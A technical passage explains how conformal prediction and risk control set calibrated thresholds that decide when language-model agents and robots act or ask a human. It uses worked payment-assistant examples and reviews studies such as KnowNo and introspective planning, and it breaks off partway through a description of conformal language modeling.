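# Conformal prediction and risk control for decisions made by language-model agents

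## How a threshold set on past cases yields a guarantee

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that limits how often a predictive model's output is wrong, for any model. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators began to develop it in the late 1990s. In the last few years, researchers have applied it to language-model agents, systems in which a language model chooses actions (tool calls, clicks, robot steps) and receives their results before choosing again.

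A language-model agent can pick a wrong action and still assign it a high probability, so an operator can learn little from the probability alone about how often the agent will err. Conformal methods leave the model unchanged and add a wrapper, an outside layer that accepts, filters or blocks the model's outputs, or escalates the decision to a human or a more trusted system. *Conformal Arbitrage* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) places such a wrapper between a main language model and a more cautious "guardian", which can be a second model or a human expert. The wrapper uses only the scores that the models return, and a few hundred logged examples are enough to set its threshold.

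Suppose an assistant pays a small firm's bills. It reads an instruction such as "pay Meyer for the June job", searches the accounts, and produces five candidate actions: pay invoice 118, pay invoice 121, pay both, pay only the deposit, or none of these. The model assigns a probability to each. The wrapper then determines whether the assistant sends a payment at once or asks the bookkeeper first.

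The wrapper needs a score, a number for how doubtful or risky a candidate is. The simplest choice is one minus the model's probability for the candidate, so a candidate with probability 0.9 scores 0.1. The wrapper also needs a calibration set of past instructions that were not used to train the model and for which the bookkeeper has recorded the right action. Someone must also choose the error level α, the error rate that the firm will tolerate.

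### The rank argument

The most widely used version of the method is split conformal prediction. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (Angelopoulos and Bates, 2021) gives a short recipe for it. The steps for the payment assistant are as follows.

1. In each of the n calibration cases, compute the score of the right action. The wrong candidates play no part.
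2. Sort these n scores from smallest to largest.
3. Take the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest as the threshold, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. For a new instruction, keep every candidate whose score is no higher than the threshold.

The candidates that remain form the prediction set. If there is exactly one, the assistant carries it out; otherwise it asks.

With n = 400 and α = 0.15, (n+1)(1−α) is 401 × 0.85 = 340.85, which rounds up to 341, so the threshold is the 341st smallest score. Suppose that score is 0.72. Then every candidate with a probability of at least 0.28 stays in the set. If the model gives invoice 118 a probability of 0.9, only that invoice stays and the agent pays it. If the model gives invoices 118 and 121 probabilities of 0.5 and 0.35, both stay and the agent asks the bookkeeper.

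Conformal prediction guarantees that the prediction set contains the right action with probability at least 1−α, here 85%. Statisticians call this probability coverage. The guarantee rests on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that reordering the calibration cases and the new case does not change their joint probability. *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing* (Campos, Farinhas and colleagues, 2024) points out that this is weaker than the usual assumption that cases are independent draws from one distribution ("i.i.d."). Such draws are always exchangeable, but exchangeable cases may also depend on one another. Agents can still break exchangeability in several ways, for instance when their own actions change which cases reach them next.

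The proof uses only the ranks of the scores, and it assumes for now that no two are equal. The new score is the score of the right action in the new case, which is unknown because nobody has labelled that case yet. Under exchangeability, each of the 401 cases is equally likely to be the new one, so when the new score is sorted with the 400 calibration scores, smallest first, it is equally likely to take any of the 401 places. The right action survives the filter exactly when the new score does not exceed the 341st smallest calibration score. This means that at most 340 calibration scores lie below the new score, so it is in one of the first 341 places. The probability is therefore 341/401, or 85.04%. For any n and α it is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is at least 1−α because of the rounding up.

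The same argument shows why the rule uses n+1 instead of n. With n, the threshold would be the 340th smallest of the 400 scores, since 340 is 85% of 400, and coverage would be 340/401, slightly under 84.8%. The shortfall is trivial here but grows as the calibration set shrinks. With 10 cases, the plain 85% point is the 9th smallest score, which covers 9/11, or about 82%, while the conformal rule picks the 10th, which covers about 91%. Tied scores don't break the guarantee, because they can only raise coverage. If the scores come from a continuous distribution, which makes ties practically impossible, coverage also stays below 1−α + 1/(n+1), so the rule is only slightly more conservative than necessary.

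The proof assumes nothing about how good the model is. Angelopoulos and Bates explain that a bad score leaves the guarantee standing but makes the prediction sets useless. In the payment example, if the five scores were replaced by independent random numbers between 0 and 1, the threshold would settle near 0.85 and each candidate would survive with a probability of about 85%. Coverage would still be 85%, but the average set would hold more than four of the five candidates. Only one candidate would remain in roughly 0.2% of cases, so the assistant would ask the bookkeeper about almost everything. A better model or a better score reduces the number of questions, and nearly all the engineering effort goes into that. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, call the choice of score the most important decision in putting the method to use.

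Instead of one minus the probability, the score can be the sum of the model's probabilities from the most likely candidate down to the right one. The proof is the same for both scores. Angelopoulos and Bates prefer the sum when cases vary a lot in difficulty, because the simpler score tends to give too little coverage on hard kinds of case and too much on easy ones.

Calibration cases must also stay out of training for the rank argument to hold. A model trained on an instruction and its right answer will tend to give that answer a lower score than it would if the case were unseen. The new case was not in training, so its score will tend to rank higher among the calibration scores than chance would put it, and the threshold will be too low. Full conformal prediction, an older variant, avoids this problem without setting data aside by refitting the model with the new case included, once for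 each answer the new case might have. This is infeasible for a large language model, but the split version needs only the existing model.

Coverage is a property of the sets, but the firm cares about payments. A coverage guarantee also limits wrong payments if the bookkeeper always answers correctly and stops the payment when the right action is not among those offered. A wrong payment can then go out only when the right action is missing from the set, which happens in at most 15% of cases. The rate of wrong payments may be lower, because some of those cases leave two wrong candidates, or none, and go to the bookkeeper as a question. *Robots That Ask For Help* (Ren, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) uses the same reasoning, with the same condition of accurate human help, to turn coverage into a task completion rate for robots.

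The same procedure can instead compute a conformal p-value for each candidate. This is the number of calibration scores at least as high as the candidate's, plus one, divided by n+1. The prediction set consists of the candidates whose p-value exceeds α. If only 30 of the 400 calibration scores are at least as high as the score of "pay both", its p-value is 31/401, about 0.08, and the wrapper drops it at α = 0.15. Campos and colleagues note the practical advantage that α doesn't have to be fixed beforehand. However, the wrapper must then store all the calibration scores instead of a single threshold.

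### The calibration set that was actually drawn

The 85% above is an average over which new case arrives and which 400 cases end up in the calibration set. This is called a marginal guarantee. The firm, however, labels its 400 cases once and then uses the resulting threshold for months. If those cases were unusually easy, the right actions had unusually low scores, and the threshold is too tight. The right action will then be missing in more than 15% of cases for as long as the firm keeps that threshold.

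For i.i.d. cases, the size of this effect can be calculated exactly. A threshold's true coverage is the share of all future scores at or below it. If scores are continuous, replacing each calibration score with the share of the population at or below it gives n independent uniform draws between 0 and 1. The threshold is the k-th smallest calibration score, with k = ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉, so its true coverage is the k-th smallest of these draws. By a standard result, that coverage follows a Beta(k, n+1−k) distribution, a bell-like curve between 0 and 1.

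With k = 341 and n = 400, this distribution is Beta(341, 60). Its mean is 341/401, which equals the marginal coverage, and its standard deviation is about 1.8 percentage points. About 48% of possible calibration sets give a true coverage below 85%, and 1% give less than about 81%. A firm that assumes its own installed threshold has at least 85% coverage is therefore nearly as likely to be wrong as right, though rarely by much.

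The remedy is to calibrate at a stricter level than the one wanted. Fix a small probability δ of drawing an unlucky calibration set, and look for the largest working level α′ at which the δ-quantile of the Beta distribution is still at least 1−α. Ren and colleagues write the condition as follows, with v = ⌊(n+1)α′⌋ (rounded down):

Beta⁻¹(δ; n+1−v, v) ≥ 1−α

They used n = 400 and δ = 0.01. With α = 0.15, these values give v = 44, because the 1% quantile of Beta(357, 44) is about 0.851, while v = 45 would lower it to about 0.848, below the required 0.85. The threshold moves from the 341st to the 357th smallest score, and the working level from 0.15 to about 0.11. With 99% confidence over the draw of the calibration set, this threshold has a coverage of at least 85% for new cases. The payment assistant has to ask more questions as a result, because a higher threshold keeps more candidates.

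More labels allow a working level closer to the target, but the gap narrows slowly because the spread of the Beta distribution shrinks only with the square root of n. With 1,000 cases instead of 400, the working level for the same guarantee is about 0.124. Angelopoulos and Bates suggest around 1,000 calibration cases as a rule of thumb. At α = 0.10, the true coverage then typically lies between 88% and 92%.

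This stronger guarantee, which holds for a given calibration set, requires i.i.d. data, whereas exchangeability suffices for the marginal guarantee, as Angelopoulos and colleagues stress in their textbook. An extreme case shows why. Suppose there are only 401 labelled instructions, and we shuffle them, use the first 400 for calibration and treat the last as the new case. The cases are exchangeable and marginal coverage is 341/401, as before. But the first 400 determine which instruction is left over, so for any given calibration set the new case is either certain to be covered or certain to be missed. The tightened threshold from above, the 357th score, still misses 44 of the 401 instructions that could be left over, so about 11% of calibration sets are unlucky, compared with at most 1% under the Beta formula. Reducing this to 1% would require the 397th score, a working level of 0.01 instead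 of 0.11. Real payment instructions are less extreme, but they do come in dependent clusters (a supplier's dispute may produce twenty similar ones in a week), and 400 such cases can carry far less information than the Beta formula assumes.

### From missing answers to losses

Coverage measures only whether the right action is in the set, so a payment of 40 euros to the wrong supplier counts the same as one of 40,000. Often there is also no list of candidates to filter, only a single proposed payment that the wrapper must let through or hold back. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) extends the method from coverage to the expected value of any bounded loss that never increases as the wrapper becomes more cautious.

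Write λ for the wrapper's caution. In the payment example each proposed payment has a risk score, the assistant sends the payment without asking if the score lies below a cutoff, and a higher λ means a lower cutoff. Each calibration case i has a loss L_i(λ), which is 1 if a harmful payment would have gone out at that setting and 0 otherwise. Let B be the largest possible loss, here 1, and R̂(λ) the average loss over the n calibration cases. The rule is to take the smallest λ for which

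n/(n+1) · R̂(λ) + B/(n+1) ≤ α

and, if no λ satisfies this, to use the most cautious setting available. The expected loss on the new case is then at most α. Besides exchangeability and the bound B, the theorem requires that the loss never rises with λ and that the most cautious setting has a loss of at most α in every case. (There is also a technical condition on how the loss jumps.) The assistant meets the last requirement easily, since at the most cautious setting it always asks and sends no harmful payment on its own.

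Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Policy Control*, describe the proof in two steps. In the first, an imaginary operator already knows the loss of the new case at every setting. This operator averages the loss over all n+1 cases and picks the smallest λ at which that average is no more than α. The choice depends only on the unordered collection of n+1 cases, and by exchangeability the new case is equally likely to be any member of that collection. Its expected loss at the operator's setting therefore equals the average, which is at most α.

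The real operator does not know the new case's loss, so they fill in the worst value, B, which contributes the term B/(n+1) to the average. This cannot lower the average, so the real operator needs a λ at least as cautious as the imaginary operator's to reach the target. Because the loss is monotone, meaning that more caution never increases it, the new case's loss at the real λ is no higher than at the imaginary one. Its expected loss is therefore also at most α.

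Split conformal prediction is the special case in which the loss is 1 when the right answer is missing from the set. With n = 400 and α = 0.15, the number of missed calibration cases plus one, divided by 401, must be at most 0.15. This allows at most 59 misses, which leaves 341 hits, so the threshold is again the 341st score.

Suppose the bookkeeper has marked 999 proposed payments as harmful or harmless, and the firm tolerates harmful executions in 1% of cases. If k harmful payments would have gone out at some setting, the left side of the rule is k/1000 + 1/1000, which stays within 0.01 as long as k is at most 9. The firm therefore sorts the harmful payments by risk score and sets the cutoff at the tenth lowest, so that the agent would execute the nine below it and ask about the rest. The harmful rate in calibration is then 9 in 999, or about 0.9%, and the remaining tenth of a percentage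 point allows for the unknown new case.

That allowance sets a floor on α. Even if no harmful payment would have gone out in calibration, the left side of the rule is still 1/(n+1), or B/(n+1) for a general loss, so no α below this value can pass. With 999 cases the lowest certifiable level is 0.1%, and if a firm sets α any lower, the wrapper always asks. To certify a rate of one harmful execution in 10,000, the firm needs at least 9,999 labelled cases, and with exactly that many, the chosen setting must have let none of the harmful ones through. Split conformal prediction has the same floor because the new score is the highest of all n+1 with probability 1/(n+1), and when it is, no threshold taken from the calibration scores would have caught it. The floor depends only on the number of labels, so a better model does not lower it.

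Losses between 0 and 1 work the same way. If the firm caps single payments at 10,000 euros, it can define the loss as the amount wrongly sent divided by 10,000. A bound of α = 0.01 then means that the expected amount wrongly sent is at most 100 euros per case. Overman and Bayati use a graded loss in their wrapper, which shortlists every action that the main model scores within λ of its highest score. If the shortlist has one entry, the wrapper executes it; otherwise the guardian picks from the list. The loss is the guardian's highest score for any action minus its highest score for an action on the shortlist. It cannot increase as λ grows, because raising λ can only add actions to the list. The resulting bound is in the units of the guardian's scores, and it applies to those scores even if they misjudge what is safe.

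Like coverage, the bound on expected loss holds on average over calibration sets. In one test, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a limit of 10% on the share of tumour pixels that an image model misses. They calibrated on 1,000 images and repeated the test over 1,000 random splits of the data. The average share missed was 9.87%, but the standard deviation across splits was 1.14 percentage points, so many single splits ended above 10%. Part of that spread was noise from the 781 images used for checking. In another task, labelling the objects in photographs, they used 4,000 calibration images, and the average was 9.96% with a standard deviation of about half a point. These were image classifiers and segmenters from 2022, not agents, but the behaviour comes from the statistics and would be the same for any model with exchangeable cases.

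A loss can easily fail to be monotone. Suppose the firm wants to limit the share of wrong payments among those the assistant sends in each daily batch. If the assistant would send two right payments and one wrong one, the share is a third. A slightly stricter cutoff that holds back one of the right payments raises the share to a half. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that for non-monotone losses, the expected loss under their rule can be arbitrarily close to B. This is because the search stops at the first setting whose average loss looks low enough. When losses can go up and down freely and there are many settings, at least one setting will look low by luck, and no later step corrects the mistake.

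A simple fix is to replace the loss at each setting with the highest loss at that setting or any stricter one. The new loss is monotone, so the guarantee holds again. This helps little unless the original loss was nearly monotone, because a high loss at a strict setting carries over to every looser one. Two 2026 works, one by Prinster and colleagues and the other a preprint by Angelopoulos, *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses*, give guarantees for non-monotone losses under added stability conditions.

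### Testing every setting

An older method avoids this issue because it does not rely on any relation between settings. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a threshold as a series of hypothesis tests. The operator lists a finite number of settings in advance and, for each one, tests the hypothesis that its true risk, the expected loss over all future cases, exceeds α. The calibration cases yield a p-value for each setting. If the setting is too risky, the probability that its p-value is at or below any given u is at most u. A small p-value is therefore evidence that the setting is safe enough, and the procedure certifies the settings for which this evidence is strong.

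When many settings are tested, an unsafe one may pass by luck, so the procedure must keep the probability of certifying any unsafe setting to at most a chosen δ. The crudest method is the Bonferroni correction, which certifies a setting only if its p-value is at most δ/N, where N is the number of settings. Fixed-sequence testing is usually better. The operator orders the settings before looking at the calibration data, say from the strictest cutoff to the loosest, tests each in turn at the full level δ, and stops at the first failure. This needs no correction for the number of tests, because the procedure can't certify any unsafe setting without first passing the earliest unsafe one in the sequence, and the probability of that is at most δ. If the order is poor, the procedure stops too soon and certifies few settings, but the guarantee still holds.

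Unlike conformal risk control, this procedure guarantees that, with probability at least 1−δ over the draw of the calibration set, every certified setting has a true risk of at most α. This is the stronger kind of guarantee, which holds for the threshold actually installed, and like the tightened α′ above, it requires i.i.d. cases. The operator may then pick any certified setting, such as the one with the fewest questions to the bookkeeper, and may use the same calibration data to choose it. The procedure may also find no setting it can certify.

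Because the tests don't require settings to be ordered by risk, the wrapper can have several thresholds. The payment assistant might combine a cutoff on the risk score with a cap on the amount, and the firm might want at most 1% harmful payments and at most 20% needless questions. Each pair of cutoff and cap is one setting, and its p-value is the larger of the p-values for the two target rates, so a setting passes only if there is strong enough evidence that it meets both targets. Conformal risk control has no direct way to do this, since a stricter cutoff reduces harmful payments but increases needless questions.

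How many cases does it take? The simplest p-value for losses between 0 and 1 comes from Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound on how far an average of independent draws can stray from its true mean:

p = exp(−2n(α − R̂)²)

if the observed risk R̂ is below α, and p = 1 otherwise. Take α = 0.10, an observed risk of 0.05 and δ = 0.05. With 500 calibration cases the exponent is −2 × 500 × 0.0025 = −2.5 and the p-value is 0.082. The setting fails, although its observed risk is only half of what the firm tolerates. With 1,000 cases the exponent doubles to −5, the p-value drops to 0.0067, and the setting passes comfortably. The break-even point is 600 cases. It moves quickly with the gap between tolerated and observed risk, which enters as a square: at an observed risk of 0.075 the firm would need about 2,400. A Bonferroni correction over 100 settings would raise the 600 to just over 1,500, which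 is the practical argument for fixed sequences.

The test needs this many cases largely because Hoeffding's inequality ignores the fact that small averages fluctuate less than mid-range ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues therefore use a sharper p-value, the Hoeffding–Bentkus, which takes the lower of two bounds and accounts for this difference. For the 500 cases that just failed, this p-value is below 0.0003. At the same observed risk of 0.05, about 180 cases would be enough to pass at δ = 0.05.

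With those 500 cases and α = 0.10, conformal risk control accepts a setting with up to 49 harmful executions in calibration and guarantees a risk of at most 10% on average over calibration sets. Learn Then Test guarantees, with 95% confidence, a risk of at most 10% for the particular calibration set used. It accepts up to roughly 35 harmful executions with the sharper p-value and 22 with Hoeffding's.

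## Robots that ask for help when several actions remain plausible

Unlike the payment assistant, a robot that follows instructions in plain language starts without a short list of candidate actions, because a language model can phrase the next step in countless ways. Ren and colleagues solved this problem with a method they call KnowNo (from "know when you don't know"). As far as they knew in 2023, they were the first to use conformal prediction for language-based planning.

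KnowNo turns planning into a multiple-choice question, so that each proposed step can be scored by the probability of a single letter, whatever the step's length. The probability of a whole sentence is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so a long sentence tends to be less probable than a short one that describes an equally good step. The model first receives a description of the scene, the instruction and a few worked examples, and writes four different candidate steps. The program adds a fifth, "an option not listed here", and shuffles the order. A second prompt then asks the model for the letter of the correct option. KnowNo applies split conformal prediction to the results, with one minus the letter's probability as the score.

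Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to place the bowl in the microwave, and both a plastic and a metal bowl are on the counter. The model might assign these (invented) probabilities:

- put the plastic bowl in the microwave: 0.46
- put the metal bowl in the microwave: 0.33
- an option not listed here: 0.12
- put the plastic bowl next to the microwave: 0.06
- put the metal bowl next to the microwave: 0.03

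If calibration has produced a threshold of 0.80, every option with a probability of at least 0.20 stays in the set. Here the first two stay, so the robot asks which bowl the person means. If the instruction had named the plastic bowl, the first option might have received 0.91 and the robot would have gone ahead. But the model can give a wrong option a high probability. If it gave the metal bowl 0.85 and the plastic one 0.08, only the metal bowl would remain, and the robot would put it in the microwave without asking. Such errors are compatible with the guarantee as long as the set omits the right step in no more than a share α of cases.

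Sometimes none of the model's four proposed steps is right, so the options also include "not listed here". In those cases, "not listed here" counts as the correct answer, so there is always a correct answer that the set can contain, and the person can tell the robot what to do instead. Other instructions have several right answers, such as "bring me a cola" when there is a Coke and a Pepsi. For these, calibration uses the acceptable option to which the model assigns the highest probability.

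### From coverage to a finished task

As with the bookkeeper's payments, a task fails only when the right step is missing from the set, so with α = 0.15 the robot completes at least 85% of tasks. This conclusion depends on four premises, and only the first is statistical.

The scenarios, each consisting of an environment, an instruction and a goal, must come independently from one distribution. Ren and colleagues drew their kitchen instructions evenly from seven types, one of which was unsafe requests like the one about the bowl. A planner that missed the right step in every unsafe request and no others would fail in one case out of seven, or 14.3%, and so meet the 85% success target. In a household where half of requests are unsafe, the same planner with the same threshold would fail half the time.

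Liang, Zhang and Fisac (2024), in *Introspective Planning*, tried a milder change. They ran KnowNo with an 85% target on 100 kitchen cases with unfamiliar objects and instructions. The set contained the intended action in 80% of cases with GPT-3.5 and 85% with GPT-4. Chance alone moves a percentage from 100 cases by three or four points, so the 80% result is only weak evidence that the new objects broke the guarantee.

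The second premise is that the person picks the right option when the robot offers it and stops the robot when it doesn't. Ren and colleagues assumed this in their experiments and left human error to future work. That is a strong assumption about someone who is busy cooking. On a set of safety-critical instructions, Liang and colleagues found that KnowNo's sets contained the intended action in 83% of cases, but 64% of the sets also included a potentially unsafe option, which left the person as the last safeguard.

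If the robot asks for help in a share h of tasks and the person answers wrongly in a share e of those, the failure rate is at most α + h·e. With α = 0.15, a question in 67% of tasks and wrong answers to 5% of the questions, the guaranteed success rate drops from 85% to just under 82%. Lowering α reduces the bound on failures by less than the change in α, because the robot then asks more often and h rises. The success rate also counts all failures equally, however serious they are. When the right step is missing from the set, a careful person stops the robot and the soup stays cold, whereas a careless one may choose the metal bowl.

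The model also plans from a text description of the scene, so that description must be correct. If an object detector reports the metal bowl as plastic, the model may give "put the plastic bowl in the microwave" a probability of 0.95, and the score won't show the mistake. Ren and colleagues had this problem with a robot arm that sorted toy food. The detector often confused dark items such as peanut butter and a meat patty, so they designed the scenes to keep such items apart, which a household won't do for its robot.

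The remaining premise is that the robot succeeds at whatever step the planner chooses. This held in simulation but not in a real kitchen.

### Simulated blocks and a real kitchen

KnowNo's 2023 experiments used language models that are now several generations old, mainly Google's PaLM 2-L. In the simulation, a robot arm moved coloured blocks and bowls on a table. One group of instructions used unusual words for objects ("receptacle" for a bowl), another vague quantities ("a few blocks"), and a third vague positions ("next to the green bowl", when the user had a particular side in mind). For each group, Ren and colleagues calibrated on 400 random scenarios, which took about an hour and a half to label, and ran 200 trials per method with a target of 85%.

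KnowNo's success rate stayed closest to the target overall. Letting the model write out the set of plausible options itself achieved only 35% task success when positions were vague. Another method queried the model 20 times with different examples in the prompt and counted how often it chose each option. This did well at looser targets but needed 20 times the computation. In some scenes the model never chose the right option, so more human help stopped improving the results.

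In the simulation, the multiple-choice format also reduced requests for help with vague quantities, where the options varied most in length. KnowNo's average set had 2.17 of the five options, and the robot asked in 79% of trials. When Ren and colleagues calibrated on the probabilities of whole sentences instead, the average set grew to 4.06 options, and the robot asked every time.

The kitchen robot, a mobile machine with an arm, stood at an office counter with drawers, waste bins and a microwave. Besides KnowNo, Ren and colleagues tested an uncalibrated method that adds options to a set, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to a chosen level. They tuned that level in simulation so that both methods would choose the right plan equally often and their help rates could be compared. They also tested two other language models on planning without the robot.

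| Method | Language model | Plan success | Task success | Average set size | Help rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.76 | 2.22 | 0.67 |
| Uncalibrated set | PaLM 2-L | 0.87 | 0.75 | 2.38 | 0.81 |
| Never asks | PaLM 2-L | 0.62 | 0.51 | – | 0 |
| KnowNo | PaLM 2-L, tuned to follow instructions | 0.86 | – | 1.86 | 0.67 |
| KnowNo | GPT-3.5 | 0.87 | – | 2.50 | 0.86 |

KnowNo asked for help in 67% of trials, compared with 81% for the uncalibrated set at the same rate of plan success. KnowNo chose the right plan in 87% of trials but completed the task in only 76%, short of its 85% target, because the robot's movements succeeded only about 86% of the time (0.87 × 0.86 ≈ 0.75). The calibration data recorded only whether a plan was right, so the threshold could not account for execution failures such as dropping the can.

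A stricter threshold could make up for the arm's failures, but the robot would then ask for help whenever there was almost any doubt about the plan. If the arm succeeds 86% of the time whatever the plan, 85% task success requires the right plan in 0.85/0.86, or almost 99%, of cases. By the Beta formula, 400 calibration cases are just enough to certify this with 99% confidence, and only if the threshold is the highest calibration score. If the arm succeeded less than 85% of the time, no planning threshold could reach the target.

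GPT-3.5, a worse language model, was strongly biased towards the letters D and E and against A and B, regardless of the options' content. Calibration compensated with larger sets, so the planner still reached its target, with 87% plan success. However, the help rate rose from 67% to 86%, which makes the planner more dependent on the person helping. If that person answers 5% of questions wrongly, the possible loss grows from about 3.4 to 4.3 percentage points.

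Ambiguous instructions have a similar effect. In another experiment, the instructions never specified which arm a two-armed robot should use. The robot's plans succeeded in 84% of planning tests, against a target of 85%, and it asked for help in 92% of cases.

### Fewer options or fewer interruptions

Ren and colleagues say that KnowNo minimises human help, by which they mean that it produces the smallest average set of any method that reaches the required coverage. This result assumes that the model's probabilities are the true ones, and GPT-3.5's preference for certain letters shows how far off a real model's probabilities can be. KnowNo's coverage guarantee still holds for such a model, but its sets are no longer guaranteed to be the smallest on average.

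A robot with a smaller average set size can still interrupt a person more often, because it asks for help whenever more than one option remains, however many there are. Suppose one robot handles 100 instructions and is left with one option in 60 cases and four options in 40. Its average set size is 2.2, and it asks for help 40 times. Another robot handles 100 instructions and is left with one option in 10 cases and two in 90. Its average set size is only 1.9, but it asks 90 times.

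In the experiments, smaller average sets did not always mean fewer questions. Using the instruction-tuned version of PaLM 2-L reduced the average set from 2.22 to 1.86 options, but the help rate stayed at 67% because the change mostly affected sets of three or four. The questions did become shorter and easier to answer. In the simulation, vague quantities led to slightly smaller sets than vague positions (2.17 options against 2.23) but a higher help rate (79% against 69%). Ren and colleagues suggest future work on a method that directly maximises the number of single-option sets.

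A low help rate isn't always good, because a robot should ask when an instruction is ambiguous. In one of Ren and colleagues' kitchen examples, the counter held a Sprite and a Coke, there were two drawers, and the instruction was to put the soda in the drawer. KnowNo kept only "open the top drawer and put the coke in it", which Ren and colleagues attribute to the model's bias towards top drawers. The user happened to want that, so the trial counts as a success without human help. If the user had wanted the other drawer, the robot would have used the wrong one without asking.

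### Changing the score or the question

Liang and colleagues measure unnecessary questions and unjustified confidence separately. Their over-ask rate is how often the robot asks for help when the instruction is unambiguous. Their over-step rate is how often the robot chooses a wrong action when it is certain.

Introspective planning keeps KnowNo's conformal step and is meant to improve the score that step uses. The language model first builds a store of explanations from 400 training tasks. For each task, it receives the options a person considers valid and writes down why they are valid. When a new instruction arrives, the program finds the three most similar stored tasks and adds them to the prompt. The model reasons about its candidate actions before choosing the letter of one. If this gives right answers higher probabilities, the calibrated threshold becomes stricter and fewer wrong options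 pass it.

On 200 kitchen instructions that included safety hazards, with GPT-4 and a target of 85%, introspective planning had an over-ask rate of 6.4%, compared with 51.3% for KnowNo. Its help rate was 63%, compared with 77.5%, and its set contained the intended action in 87.5% of cases, compared with 84.5%. About half of KnowNo's sets contained an option that did not fit the instruction, such as an apple when the user had asked for a soda, compared with 27.5% of the sets from introspective planning.

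Introspective planning had an over-step rate of 21.6%, compared with 35.3% for KnowNo, but this difference overstates the improvement. Wrong actions amount to no more than about 8% of all instructions for either method, which is the over-step rate multiplied by the share of cases in which the method was certain (at most 22.5% for KnowNo and up to 37% for introspective planning). The clear gain is that introspective planning asks fewer unnecessary questions.

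Liang and colleagues also let the model name the valid options directly after its reasoning, without any conformal step. These direct answers did better than the conformal version on most measures. They included the intended action in 96.5% of cases, led to no unnecessary questions and had an over-step rate of 3.8%. The help rate was 67.5%, only slightly higher than with the conformal version. The probability of a single letter apparently loses much of the information in the reasoning. With direct answers, however, users can't set α and have no guarantee when the model changes. With GPT-3.5 on the same task, the success rate of direct answers fell to 91% and their over-step rate rose to 16.7%, while the conformal version's success rate stayed at its 85% target.

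The preprint *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (2026) changes the score in another way, by separating what the person wants from what the robot can do. Suppose a robot is told to insert a block into a hole and there are two holes, but every movement it can produce ends in the right-hand one. A model that compares only these movements may be very confident, since they all lead to the same result. The new score first assigns probabilities to the two possible intentions, then to each behaviour given the intention. The left hole therefore stays in the calculation even though no available movement reaches it. The preprint reports high coverage and a lower help rate. It also adds further training of the robot's low-level control as a third response, besides acting and asking. This partly addresses the premise that failed in KnowNo's kitchen.

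Vision-language-action models turn camera images and instructions directly into movements. They do not naturally produce a list of sentences to show a person, so KnowNo's method needs more adaptation to work with them. *INSIGHT* (2025) deals with when these models should request help, and *SentryVLA* (2026) uses uncertainty to choose among their actions.

*Surrogate Uncertainty for Black-box Visual Grounding* (2026), another preprint, includes a conformal method that changes what the robot asks. The method produces a set of regions in a camera image that should contain the object the person means, and the robot asks the person to confirm one region at a time until it finds the object. The size of the set matters more directly here than in KnowNo because each additional region can require another question.

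### Looking again and telling a partner

A robot that is uncertain can also collect more information itself. Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Explore until Confident*, study robots that walk through a building to answer a multiple-choice question such as whether the dishwasher is open. At each stop, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images) gives a probability for every answer and a relevance between 0 and 1 for the current view. Apart from a constant, the score of an answer is

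relevance × (1 − probability of the answer)

Suppose the threshold for this product is 0.5. The robot faces a blank wall, with relevance 0.05, but the model still gives "closed" 0.9 and "open" 0.1. Their scores are 0.005 and 0.045, both below the threshold, so the robot keeps both answers. Later the dishwasher comes into view, the relevance is 0.9, and the model gives "open" 0.95 and "closed" 0.05. The score of "closed" is about 0.86, so the robot removes it for good. The robot stops searching when only one answer remains. To make one threshold valid for the whole search, calibration uses the highest score the right answer received at any step of each past search.

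In simulation, with 300 questions for calibration and 200 for testing, the robot using the conformal rule reached 58% success with about 71% of the allowed steps. A rule that stops at a fixed relevance threshold needed 85% of the allowed steps to reach the same success rate. Stopping when the model's answer was confident enough worked much worse, because the model often gave confident answers while the robot was looking at an empty wall. In six trials with a real robot, the conformal rule and the relevance rule each got four answers right, and the conformal rule needed fewer steps in two of them.

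These success rates are low for a method with a coverage guarantee because nobody helps the robot choose from the set. If several answers remain when time runs out, the robot takes the model's highest-scoring answer from the most relevant view. A strict α keeps the right answer in the set more often but also makes the robot guess more often. Success levelled off at around 60% even when the robot used every step, mostly because the vision-language model misread views that showed the right object. When Ren, Clark and colleagues trained the model on 300 of the questions, success on the other 200 rose from 56.2% to 68.1%.

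A wrapper can also filter the messages that robots in the same house send each other. In the preprint *CommCP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave each of two simulated robots three questions about the same home. When one robot sees an object, a language model labels the object as the other robot's target, probably close to that target, or irrelevant. The robot reports the object only if the model chooses one of the first two labels with a probability above a threshold.

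The test covered 420 questions in 70 homes. The communicating robots answered 68% correctly after 0.4 units of normalised time, while robots that explored by a fixed rule without messages needed 0.8 units to reach 65%. Without the filter, robots that exchanged messages did almost no better than robots that searched separately. Mentioning the same number of randomly chosen objects did not help either, so the gain came from the choice of objects.

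It is less clear that this filter carries a conformal guarantee. Zhang and colleagues set the thresholds at the 0.6 and 0.82 quantiles of the calibration probabilities, and the robots send only messages with probabilities at or above them. Roughly 40% and 18% of the calibration cases would pass, whereas a conformal set with a 95% target includes about 95% of correct answers. The stated bound also sets the guaranteed coverage equal to the probability threshold instead of the standard 1−α. The user sets the cutoff for accepting a final answer by hand, without calibration. The experiment is good evidence that robots should send only confident messages, but it does not establish how often those messages are correct.

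## Filtered sets of generated outputs, and what an agent can do with them

The robots in KnowNo chose among four proposed steps and "not listed here", so a program could score every option. An agent that writes a report, a proof or a ten-step plan has no such list. There are too many possible texts to score, and changing one word can make a correct text wrong. A wrapper for free text therefore has to build its set from texts the model has generated. It must determine how many to draw, which to keep and, in some methods, which sentences to cut.

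### Drawing answers until one is probably good

Quach, Fisch and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Language Modeling*, calibrate the sampling procedure itself. For each prompt, their program repeats these steps up to a fixed maximum, which was 20 in the experiments:

1. Draw a new answer from the model.
2. Discard it if its estimated quality is below a threshold.
3. Discard it if it is too similar to an answer already in the set.
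4. Otherwise add it to the set, and stop if confidence in the whole set has reached a third threshold.

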